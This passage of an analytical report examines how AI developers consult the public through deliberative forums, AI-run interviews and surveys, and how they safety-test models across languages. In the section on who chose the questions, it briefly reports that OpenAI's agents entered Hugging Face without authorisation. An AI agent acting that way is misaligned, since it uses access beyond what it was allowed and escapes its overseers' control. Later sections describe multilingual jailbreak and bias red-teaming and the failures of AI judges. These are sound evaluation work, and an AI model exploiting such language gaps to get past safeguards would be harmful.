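| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

This result favors the sponsor, so it needs the most careful check, but the 2023 comparison with the control group covers only the proposals. The increase could come from the arguments, from enjoying the weekend or from trying the technology. The share of Americans who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two 2023 surveys.

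But participants also became more likely to agree with a criticism of chatbots. After the forum, 69% of American participants agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, up from 57.3%, and agreement rose by about as much in Spain.

The American figures also show how little a weekend can do against a wider trend. Americans who had discussed AI in 2025 were still less positive about it than Americans who had not yet done so in 2023. (The Stanford report puts the fall between the two post-forum figures at 9.7 points, but 54.4% and 47.2% are 7.2 points apart.)

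Participants learned what AI terms mean more readily than how the technology works. In Germany in 2023, the share who could say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or state false information as fact, rose from 39.5% to 60%. In the American forum of 2025, the share who could identify "frontier AI" rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, but only 47.2% knew how AI models learn, up from 40%, and 13.4% knew what kind of data language models use, hardly more than before. Siu argues that organisers can teach people enough to judge AI policy. These results suggest that a weekend may prepare people to say what they want from a chatbot but not to assess a safety test.

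### Five more countries

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents with participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, one purpose was to extend public input to the Global South, although one of the five countries, Saudi Arabia, is high-income.

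The discussions took place in English, Hindi, Turkish and Arabic. Nigerians and South Africans had to take part in English, which leaves out people who are comfortable only in Hausa, Yoruba or Zulu. Hindi and English also reach only some of India's people. Joining a video forum also requires a steady internet connection, so a sample can match a country's ages and education levels and still miss much of its population.

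The participants considered 19 proposals. They preferred to choose whether an agent remembers their habits and to be reminded that it can, and they wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before answering. They were uneasy about agents that complete tasks without showing what they are doing. These findings come from CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's laboratory. Some opinions moved differently from those in 2023. For example, support for the claim that AI will make people feel less lonely fell in 2024, after rising at least slightly in all four countries the year before.

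About 1,000 people formed a control group. CDDRL reports that its members resembled the participants in background and attitudes to AI, but gives no figures for how much their opinions changed. The large increases in positive views in Nigeria, Turkey and India may therefore be partly due to events outside the forum.

Meta and Stanford also emphasise different parts of the results. Meta interprets them as broad support for personalised AI within suitable limits, while Stanford's CDDRL leads with transparency, consent and data security. Both descriptions fit the results, but a product manager who read only about the broad support would build something different from one who read the conditions first.

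### Agents and glasses in 2025

The first industry-wide forum took place in November 2025, when 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that academics and civil society organisations checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and that some of them later answered participants' questions. The Collective Intelligence Project was one of these organisations, and its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* links the forum to its own international surveys, the Global Dialogues.

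Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent had to protect their privacy or get their approval before a final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture, but wanted the agent to ask about it rather than guess from their location or language. Neither Meta's nor Stanford's summary gives before-and-after figures, so it is unclear how much discussion shaped the opinions people held afterwards.

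The figures are much fuller for a separate Meta forum held the same month, in which 319 Americans discussed AI glasses. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, mostly because participants worried about cheating, privacy and data security. The share who wanted no rules for glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%.

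The same forum shows how percentages can mislead. Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses at work or school rose from 30.4% to 36%, but opposition also rose, from 45.8% to 49.7%, because many people had stopped answering "don't know". The average rating did not change significantly.

This forum had a control group, which filled in both surveys, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares the two groups only before the event, so its analysis cannot separate the effect of discussion from other causes. Discussion probably explains much of the 18-point rise in opposition, because the rise was large and happened over a short period, but the smaller changes are harder to interpret.

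Most participants (87%) found the event valuable, but one in five agreed that the discussion software sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The report does not explain what those people had noticed. This is worth finding out because the software ran every small group, so a consistent bias would affect all of them.

### A machine that writes the group's statement

Stanford's software replaces the moderator, but people still talk to each other. Researchers at Google DeepMind went further with the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that fair discussion can lead people to agreement. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in the journal Science in October 2024.

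Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks a winner by a simulated vote. The members then criticise the winning statement, the language model revises it in response, and the members choose again.

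The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Participants' views also tended to move closer together. A virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population produced similar results.

A preference of 56% is a modest lead. The human mediators were other participants whom the researchers had paid to write well, so the result does not show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator. The machine also doesn't check facts, and its users hear from no experts, so a false claim in one person's opinion can become the basis of a statement the group agrees on. Agreement is also a doubtful measure of success, because people may accept a vague statement that commits them to nothing. The summary of Canada's consultation similarly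 made its experts seem more united than they were.

The main attraction is speed, since a developer could put a question to hundreds of groups within days, which would fit into a pause like OpenAI's in September 2026. But participants exchange text with a model and never talk to each other. They can learn where others stand, but they can't hear a nurse explain what happened on her ward or ask her about it. It would also be awkward for an AI company to use its own model to write down what the public thinks of its AI. An outside body could run the system, or participants could compare the model's statements with drafts by a person they trust.

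### Who chose the questions

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which had many Meta users. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford. The proposals concerned how chatbots should treat users: whether they may cause offence, seem human, remember conversations or act as a romantic partner. None addressed whether a company should release a model, when it should stop training one or which dangers it should test for.

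The later forums covered similar topics. In 2024 the two guiding questions were how agents should offer personal, proactive help and how agents and users should interact. The industry-wide forum asked how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. It sought feedback on questions the industry was already considering, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. All of these questions presuppose that the companies will build agents.

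The forum on glasses also left out an option that participants might have liked, which was to give bystanders a say. Participants worried repeatedly about recording bystanders who had not agreed to it. But when the survey asked who should decide how people use the glasses in public, the options were the wearer, companies, governments, the AI assistant or no rules. Letting the wearer decide won with 67.9%.

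One argument for a narrow agenda is that a company is more likely to use advice about a feature it is currently designing. Another is that people know more about their own privacy than about cyberattacks. Governments also limit the agenda. Canning Malkin, a researcher who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that public bodies rarely come to assemblies neutral or willing to accept whatever citizens propose.

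The industry-wide forum came close to one safety question, since requiring approval before an agent takes a final step is a way of controlling it. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face without authorisation. Requiring approval for purchases would not have prevented that. The same participants could have discussed how far a company may let agents act alone inside its own laboratory, but nobody asked them to.

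### What the companies did with the answers

Meta made no agreement with the participants of the 2023 forum about what it would do with their views, and some of them were unsure why the company was consulting them or what would happen next. Rose, who worked on governance at Meta at the time, told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real" and accepted that people would want proof that a company used the results. The forums carried no promise like the one Meta has made about its Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on disputed posts. Meta has committed in advance to carry out the board's decisions on individual cases unless doing so would break the law.

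When Meta released the results in April 2024, it said it was sharing them so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit too (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). Five months later, Meta (2024) wrote that the input had been "important in shaping the ongoing development of our AI products and services", but it did not name a product in that sentence. In its summary of the 2025 industry-wide forum, Meta set out the findings and called public consultation an important step, but did not say what it had changed.

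The other companies were no more specific in the statements Stanford published. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which she listed as security, privacy and safeguards. If the company was already focusing on these, the forum did not change Cohere's plans.

Meta had also consulted people in 32 countries in 2022, about bullying and harassment in the metaverse, its virtual-reality worlds. The Behavioural Insights Team evaluated that forum and an earlier one on climate content to find out what made them engaging and easy to use, and it calls the lessons key to the success of the 2023 forum. Participants thus influenced how Meta consulted the next group of people, but the team describes no change to the rules of the metaverse.

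The companies may have acted on the results without saying so. A designer might have read that between 78% and 88% of participants in each country wanted to be able to see and delete their saved conversations, and dropped a plan to make that difficult. But if Meta had already planned to include a delete button, its uptake of the results would look high even though the public had no influence on the decision.

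Meta could settle part of the question by saying whether its glasses will ever record without a command from the wearer, which 72.7% of participants opposed. Democracy Technologies suggests that companies commit to a particular form of response before a forum begins. Meta, for example, could have promised to publish its decision on automatic recording within six months and to give reasons if it went against the participants.

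Siu announced a second industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. In summer 2026, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's list of its polls on technology still ended with the 2025 forums. The lab expected its symposium on 27 July, open only to invited companies and researchers, to produce guidelines for building safe agents. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* lists trust, public knowledge of AI and obstacles to adopting it among the symposium's topics. As in Canada's strategy, public doubt appears there mainly as something that slows adoption.

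## Surveys and AI-run interviews across countries and languages

Extending questionnaires and AI-run interviews to new countries and languages costs much less than extending group discussions. Meta's discussion forums on AI covered no more than five countries at a time. In one week of December 2025, Anthropic interviewed 80,508 people, about 50 times as many as took part in Meta's 2023 forum, across 159 countries.

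A large survey can still give poor information about small groups. If a community makes up 1% of a country, a representative survey of 1,000 people will include about ten of its members. A survey of 10,000 would include about 100, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points for that community. Researchers can deliberately recruit more members of a small group, but only if they can reach them. Even a very large survey will miss people who are offline or who don't speak any language it offers.

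### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews. According to Anthropic's description of the tool, researchers set a study's goals, Claude drafts the questions, and the researchers refine them. Claude interviews participants in their own language and adapts its follow-up questions to their answers. It then sorts the answers into themes and picks out quotations, and researchers check the results.

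*What 81,000 people want from AI* covers participants who used 70 languages, and Anthropic believes it is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever. The largest earlier studies the company found, including the World Bank's Voices of the Poor, had about 60,000 participants each. However, the World Bank's researchers sought out poor people, while Anthropic heard from Claude users who accepted an invitation.

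The interviewer first asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Later it asked whether AI could develop in ways that conflicted with their vision or values. Claude sorted the responses, labeling each person's answers with one main hope and any number of concerns. The most common concern was unreliability (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Weak governance came up in 14.7% of interviews and malicious use in 13%. Only 6.7% raised existential risk, which includes AI escaping human control, while 11.7% complained that AI was too restricted.

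These percentages depend heavily on how Claude sorted the interviews. It found that 37% of people discussed unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions when it counted mentions anywhere in the interview. Claude also had to infer much that the interviewer never asked about. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), 42% of respondents gave no clear indication of whether AI had made them more productive. The company warns there that its inferences about people's occupations and career stages could be wrong.

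Claude conducted the interviews and was also the product being discussed. One South Korean described losing a friend after talking more "with you". People may be more polite to an interviewer they rely on, or more candid if they don't feel judged. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning some participants to a human interviewer or a plain written form.

AI-run interviews let people raise issues that a questionnaire's designers might have missed. An entrepreneur in Cameroon said AI took 30 seconds to find a payment platform available in the region, a search that would otherwise have taken a month. Another in Uganda said African founders struggle to get funding, so building working technology was probably the only way into the market. These accounts can't show how common such problems are, but they could help someone write a better survey.

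### How the answers differed by region

Anthropic's main report counts interviews by region rather than by language. The table gives its rounded counts for the eight regions with the most interviews (Oceania and the Middle East also had about 2,000 each).

| Region | Interviews | Not positive about AI | Worried about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
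| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 28.3% | 19.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |

The middle column of percentages, which Anthropic labels "negative", seems to include people whose attitude Claude rated as neutral. The column's average of 33% and the 67% of all interviewees who were positive add up to 100%.

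North America supplied about 60 interviews per million inhabitants and sub-Saharan Africa fewer than two. Sim reports in *81,000 People Share their Views on AI* that Britain alone supplied 3,219, more than the whole of sub-Saharan Africa. Central Asia had fewer than 500, so few speakers of Uzbek or Kazakh can have taken part. The software worked in seventy languages, but that does not mean Anthropic can report what the speakers of each language think.

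Interviewees' concerns varied more by region than their overall attitudes did. In North America, 18% worried about governance, compared with 12% in East Asia, where worries about losing the ability to think (18%) and about loss of meaning (13%) were more prominent. Western Europeans worried unusually often about surveillance and privacy (17%). In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America.

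Anthropic suggests that people in poorer countries may see new technology as a way to get ahead, and that many of their workplaces do not yet use AI. It also acknowledges that its users there are probably early adopters. Claude may also have overlooked more concerns in languages it handles less well. Bilingual readers could test this by classifying a random sample of interviews in each major language without seeing Claude's labels.

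Reports can easily present differences between users as differences between nations. The Indian Express' *Anthropic study reveals what users expect from AI and what worries them* described participants in Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom as generally more sceptical, although at least 60% were positive in every country. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it first wrote that 67% of "people" worldwide view AI positively, and changed the word to "interviewees" the day after publication.

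### Asking people who do not use Claude

Anthropic (2026) published a survey of the American public in June, the first in a series called the Anthropic Public Record. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. YouGov set quotas within each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, then weighted the answers to match the census. The survey includes people who never use AI, but only those who are online.

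The interviews and the survey covered several of the same worries, with very different results.

| Worry | Claude users who raised it in an interview | Americans who were worried when shown it in a list |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy (survey: job loss) | 22.3% | 64% |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 16.3% | 56% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | 52% |
| AI that escapes human control | 6.7% | 27% |

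The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that rogue AI ranked last among the 20 harms listed in a survey.

Part of the gap must come from differences between Claude users and Americans in general, but the wording probably matters more. People shown a list of worries agree to many that they would not think of themselves. Anthropic also counted everyone who chose at least "somewhat worried" on a five-point scale. A campaigner could quote either 6.7% or 27% from Anthropic's research as the share of people who fear losing control of AI.

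The survey gives some idea of how studying only users distorts the results. Among Americans who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who do not use AI at all. Worry about dependence on AI also differed by 16 points. But the heaviest users favoured government involvement at almost the same rate as the public (74% and 71%). The interviews may therefore understate people's fears but reflect what they want from government more accurately.

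Positive views of AI extend beyond Claude users. In 34 of 37 countries, Gallup found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

More Americans wanted AI companies held accountable than wanted development slowed. Asked to choose up to three ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% picked legal liability for companies that cause harm, 44% putting safety before growth, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slower development. AI companies were trusted to make decisions about the technology by 15%, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing that result about its own industry.

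### How weighting shrinks a sample

Researchers can correct an uneven sample by giving more weight to people from groups with too few respondents. The cost is precision, because the result then depends on fewer people. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the effective sample size, which is the size of an evenly weighted random sample that would be about as precise:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

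Here w is each respondent's weight. Suppose a country is half urban and half rural, and a survey reaches 90 urban residents and 10 rural ones. Each urban respondent gets a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56, and each rural respondent a weight of 50/10, or 5. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 278, so n_eff = 100²/278 ≈ 36. The table shows the effect of more uneven samples.

| Urban respondents | Rural respondents | Weight of each rural answer | Effective sample | Margin of error |
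|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 90 | 10 | 5 | 36 | ±16 points |
| 98 | 2 | 25 | 8 | ±35 points |

In the last case, one rural resident who misreads a question can move the national result by 25 points.

For the Public Record survey, YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states regardless of population. This allows Anthropic to report on small states but makes the national figures less precise. Anthropic gives a national margin of error of ±0.6 points for the 51,993 respondents, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±0.4. If the stated margin allows for weighting, the survey is about as precise nationally as a simple random sample of 27,000 people. For Wyoming, the stated margin of ±9.1 points implies an effective sample of only about 116.

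Weighting the regions by population in the same way would reduce Anthropic's 80,508 interviews to the equivalent of roughly 30,000, based on the rounded counts, which is still a very large sample. The study's main weakness is that weighting assumes the Claude users in a region think like people there who have never heard of Claude. Weighting also cannot correct for places where almost nobody was interviewed, such as mainland China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The 10,000 interviews from East Asia are therefore a poor guide to the views of most people in the region.

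### A thousand people from 70 countries

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which helped Anthropic collect rules from the public in 2023, uses a smaller but more balanced sample. CIP surveys people about AI roughly every two months in its Global Dialogues. It told a reader that one round surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries, in a sample it called representative. Participants come from Prolific, a company whose members sign up for paid online studies and which sets quotas to make each group resemble the world's population.

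The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reports in *Global Dialogues* that its sessions last 15 to 60 minutes and take place on Remesh, an online discussion platform. An earlier project on the same platform, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), first taught participants about an issue and then had them discuss it in writing. It ranked their answers by how much support they had across different groups, much as Polis looks for statements with such support. CIP calls its own sessions deliberative, but participants have far less time to reconsider their opinions than in a six-hour Stanford forum.

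The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has published conflicting figures for 2025. *Democracy and AI* counts six dialogues and over 10,000 participants, while the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts seven rounds and more than 6,000 people. The lower total is more consistent with rounds of about 1,000 people.

A round of 1,000 people across 70 countries averages about 14 per country, too few to compare Kenya with Ghana. If the quotas matched the world's population, sub-Saharan Africa would have about 155 participants per round, with a margin of error of at least 8 points. CIP can pool several rounds when it repeats a question, and it has made the data public so that others can check its results.

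In the 2025 rounds, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but only 28% would let an AI system break rules or overrule the authorities when its own calculations favoured doing so. These answers are compatible, since people may think highly of an AI's judgement without wanting it in charge. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also reports broad support for safeguards on personal agents and automated decisions. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that participants trusted their chatbots but not the companies that make them. Trust in AI companies was comparatively high in Asia, at 31.9%, where trust in government was lower, while the reverse was true in Europe.

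The 58% figure needs careful interpretation because the question compares an imagined AI with real politicians, whose faults people know. Some people also tend to agree with any statement an interviewer puts to them, and this tendency differs between countries. CIP could test for this by giving half the participants the opposite statement, that local representatives could make better decisions than AI, and checking whether about as many people disagree with it as agree with the original.

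### Why it matters who is asked

Developers use people's ratings to train and compare models, so an unbalanced group of raters can affect the models as well as the reported results. The main early evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). For this study, 1,500 people from 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers could link every score to a survey of the person who gave it.

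The ranking of the models changed depending on who scored them. Suppose, for example, that 70% of American raters and 40% of Kenyan raters prefer model A to model B. A panel of 80 Americans and 20 Kenyans will favour A by 64 votes to 36, while a panel of 20 Americans and 80 Kenyans will favour B by 54 to 46. A developer that hired only the first panel would conclude that people prefer A.

Kirk and colleagues let PRISM participants choose many of their own topics, and the topics differed between groups. A model may therefore have done badly in one region because people there asked harder questions. Participants also had to be comfortable in English, as in OpenAI's later study in 19 countries, so PRISM is better evidence about differences between countries than between languages.

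In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied 15,000 participants in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found that their preferences varied more than the answers of 21 leading models. Even a balanced panel cannot choose an answer that none of the models offers, so developers who want to learn from a wider public need a wider range of both answers and raters.

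### Translation, literacy and internet access

An accurate translation can still change how people understand a question. Spanish uses *seguridad* for both "safety" and "security". A Spanish speaker who agrees that companies should put *seguridad* before growth may be thinking of hackers, while an English speaker may be thinking of a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. The usual check, in which a second translator translates the question back into English, would not catch this, because "safety" is a correct translation of *seguridad*. Interviewers need to ask a few people what they think the question means.

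CIP's questions are machine-translated into seven languages, and people then adapt the wording to local usage. Prolific recommends a 20-person pilot before the first round to check timing, question order and the technology. Split across seven languages, that would be about three people per language, too few to reveal many misunderstandings. The seven most common first languages are the mother tongues of little more than a third of the world's population, so even a survey in all seven would require most people to answer in a second language or not at all.

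An online study also leaves out people with no internet connection, about 2.2 billion in 2025 by the International Telecommunication Union's estimate. Others share a phone, and whoever controls it will usually answer the questions. Typing long answers is difficult for people who read and write poorly. These barriers often affect the same people, so a quota for rural women may fill with graduates who own smartphones.

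Voice tools can help people who cannot read a questionnaire take part. Gibson and colleagues (2019) tested automated health surveys in Bangladesh and Uganda, in which people listened to recorded questions and answered by pressing keys. Offering phone credit to randomly chosen people raised the response rate in both countries, but a larger payment worked no better than a smaller one. Payment may not have the same effect on AI-run interviews, because explaining how one feels about losing control of technology is much harder than pressing a key.

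A spoken AI interview would also need software that recognises the speaker's accent and dialect. AI models' accuracy and safety vary between languages, so the people a voice tool is meant to include may get the worst interviews. Anthropic's interviews in 70 languages show that software can hold written conversations with a wide variety of users, but all of them were already using Claude.

Local facilitators can explain a question, notice confusion and help people who do not type. When Missions Publiques organised a citizens' dialogue on the internet and AI during the pandemic, some countries met in person and others online. Participants watched an introductory video in their local language that included interviews with experts and citizens, and then talked in groups, according to Participedia. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* describes sessions of up to six hours held with ordinary people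 in Nigeria, Japan and Germany in 2024. Participants assessed the risks of AI in education, public services or the arts and proposed measures to deal with them.

Facilitators cost more and can influence the answers, especially if the facilitators come from an organisation that people depend on for help. Online discussion has advantages where travel is dangerous. *‘Generative CI’ through Collective Response Systems* (2023) reports that the United Nations used Remesh to hear from thousands of people across a war-torn country.

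These projects show that the formats are practical, but they are weaker evidence that the formats bring in people who would otherwise stay silent. A trial could test this by randomly offering villages a written survey, a voice survey or a visit from a facilitator who speaks the local language, then comparing who took part and whether they understood the questions. The cost per participant would matter too, since the budget for one well-run village meeting might pay for hundreds of online answers.

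### What the sponsors did with the answers

Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, reinforced the importance of work already under way and raised new questions. It promised to study whether Claude improves people's lives over time, since most of the hopes people described came down to living better. It also said it was designing further research around some of the most common concerns. These are changes to its research agenda, and Anthropic does not name any rule, safeguard or release decision that the interviews changed.

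When Anthropic published the Public Record results, it pointed to two policy proposals it had recently announced. One calls for compulsory independent safety tests of frontier models and for government power to block or recall dangerous AI systems. The other deals with job losses and other economic effects. Anthropic calls the proposals "relevant to these findings" but does not claim that the survey led to them. Its summary of the proposals leaves out the measure Americans chose most often, holding AI companies legally liable for harm.

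CIP says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the Global Dialogues to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It also says that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa drew on the findings in advisory reports and plans for buying AI systems. CIP does not identify the reports or say which tests would have been different without the dialogues. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners, which gives it better access to developers than most outside groups have, but also a reason to describe their use of its work generously.

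CIP wants several governments and AI companies to be using public input routinely by 2027 when they decide whether to release or buy a model. An institute that already uses the dialogues could publish its list of planned tests before and after a round, marking those it added because of what participants said.

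## Safety testing in more languages and by local communities

Developers build most safeguards in English, so people who use the same product in Hausa or Bengali may get less protection. Developers can learn from surveys what people fear from AI, but to learn whether a model gives dangerous answers in those people's language, someone has to write test prompts and judge the replies. Testing is also a form of participation, because whoever writes the prompts and grades the replies decides what counts as a failure.

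### How large the gap is

According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Deng and co-authors found in 2024 that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users were not seeking it.

The best models have since done much better. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared the safety scores of 14 models on 670 English prompts with their scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages, using another AI model as the judge. The larger set apparently includes the English prompts, which makes the gap between English and the other languages look smaller than it is. The last column below excludes them, assuming each language has the same number of prompts.

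| Model | English | All four languages | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Across the 12 models without a perfect score, the average drop from English to the full set was only 0.03. Scores depended far more on the model than on the language. But the prompts were too easy to reveal any remaining language gap in the top two models, which had perfect scores, and four languages are a tiny share of the languages people speak.

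Smaller models that anyone can download still show a safety gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with 75 prompts in English and found no unsafe answers. When the same prompts were translated into five other languages, 35 of the 375 answers were unsafe (9.3%). The rate ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. The paper's statistical test treats the 375 translated prompts as separate, although they are 75 prompts in five languages, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. Software translated the prompts, a small AI model graded the answers, and no native speaker checked the grades.

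*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages spoken by over 1.2 billion people. Safety judgements of the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. This figure depends heavily on how many languages have to match, so it doesn't show that safety is almost random. If all 12 must agree, a model that independently gives a safe answer 84% of the time in each language will be consistent on only about 12% of prompts (0.84^12 ≈ 0.12). Some models refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts, while others let unsafe content through.

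One possible cause is that a model understands a harmful request without connecting it to its safety training. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the internal activity of models given prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most pairs of language and model, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the refusal signal they produced in English. This signal is internal to the model, so it does not show how many harmful answers users would receive.

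Developers of guard models, which filter prompts and answers for harm, now advertise wide language coverage. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* points out that their multilingual data relies heavily on machine translation of English examples. Such a filter may miss a threat that only a Kannada speaker would make, even if it recognises threats translated from English into Kannada.

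### Ten languages, two models

In 2025, government testers from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain ran a joint safety test in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

Singapore's AI safety institute led the exercise. The testers started with 699 prompts from existing collections, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set. People and software did the translation, and native speakers checked the results. The institute then gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers,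 and staff who knew each language graded them again. Where the grades differed, the human grade counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Other languages generally scored slightly below English, within about 10 to 15%. Defences against jailbreaks were weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili only about half the answers were acceptable for at least one model. On privacy, though, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

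The test also showed that an AI judge can be unreliable. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. People found 111 of the 800 Japanese answers to one set of prompts unacceptable, but the AI judge had passed 59 of those 111. Without human graders, the testers would have reported an unacceptable rate of 6.5% instead of 13.9%. The graders could see the AI's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them agree with it more often.

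Many of the answers the AI judge missed began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In Kiswahili, the judge did not recognise a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. In studies that relied on AI judges alone, an apparent difference between languages may therefore partly reflect how well the judge works in each one.

Canada's section on Cantonese shows that a test can fail even when its prompts are translated well. The Canadian team translated the prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so copying it there was legal.

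The results are only indicative, since they mostly rest on one run per language and a few graders. A later exercise tested AI agents in English and eight other languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that it used two AI judges, having learned from the earlier test. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, dangers its staff had chosen themselves. Automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

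### Testers from nine Asian countries

Singapore had already tried asking people in each country which harms to look for. In late 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 specialists in language, society and culture from nine Asian countries to test four models for bias. They first held online workshops to agree on the most important biases in each country. India added caste to the list and South Korea added physical appearance (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, 2025).

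The testers wrote as ordinary users and did not know which model they were talking to. Questions that sounded positive, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked especially well at drawing out biased answers. The testers flagged 2,209 answers, and trained graders accepted 1,335 of them as biased. In 86.1% of the accepted cases, a single prompt was enough to produce the bias. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online and flagged 3,104 answers, of which graders accepted 1,887.

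In the in-person event, 69.4% of the biased answers came from prompts in regional languages and 30.6% from English ones. These percentages don't measure how often prompts in each language produced bias. If testers had sent 700 prompts in regional languages and 300 in English, and 10% of each had produced bias, regional languages would still account for 70% of the biased answers. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the result, but treats it as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. To show that, it would need the total number of prompts in each language.

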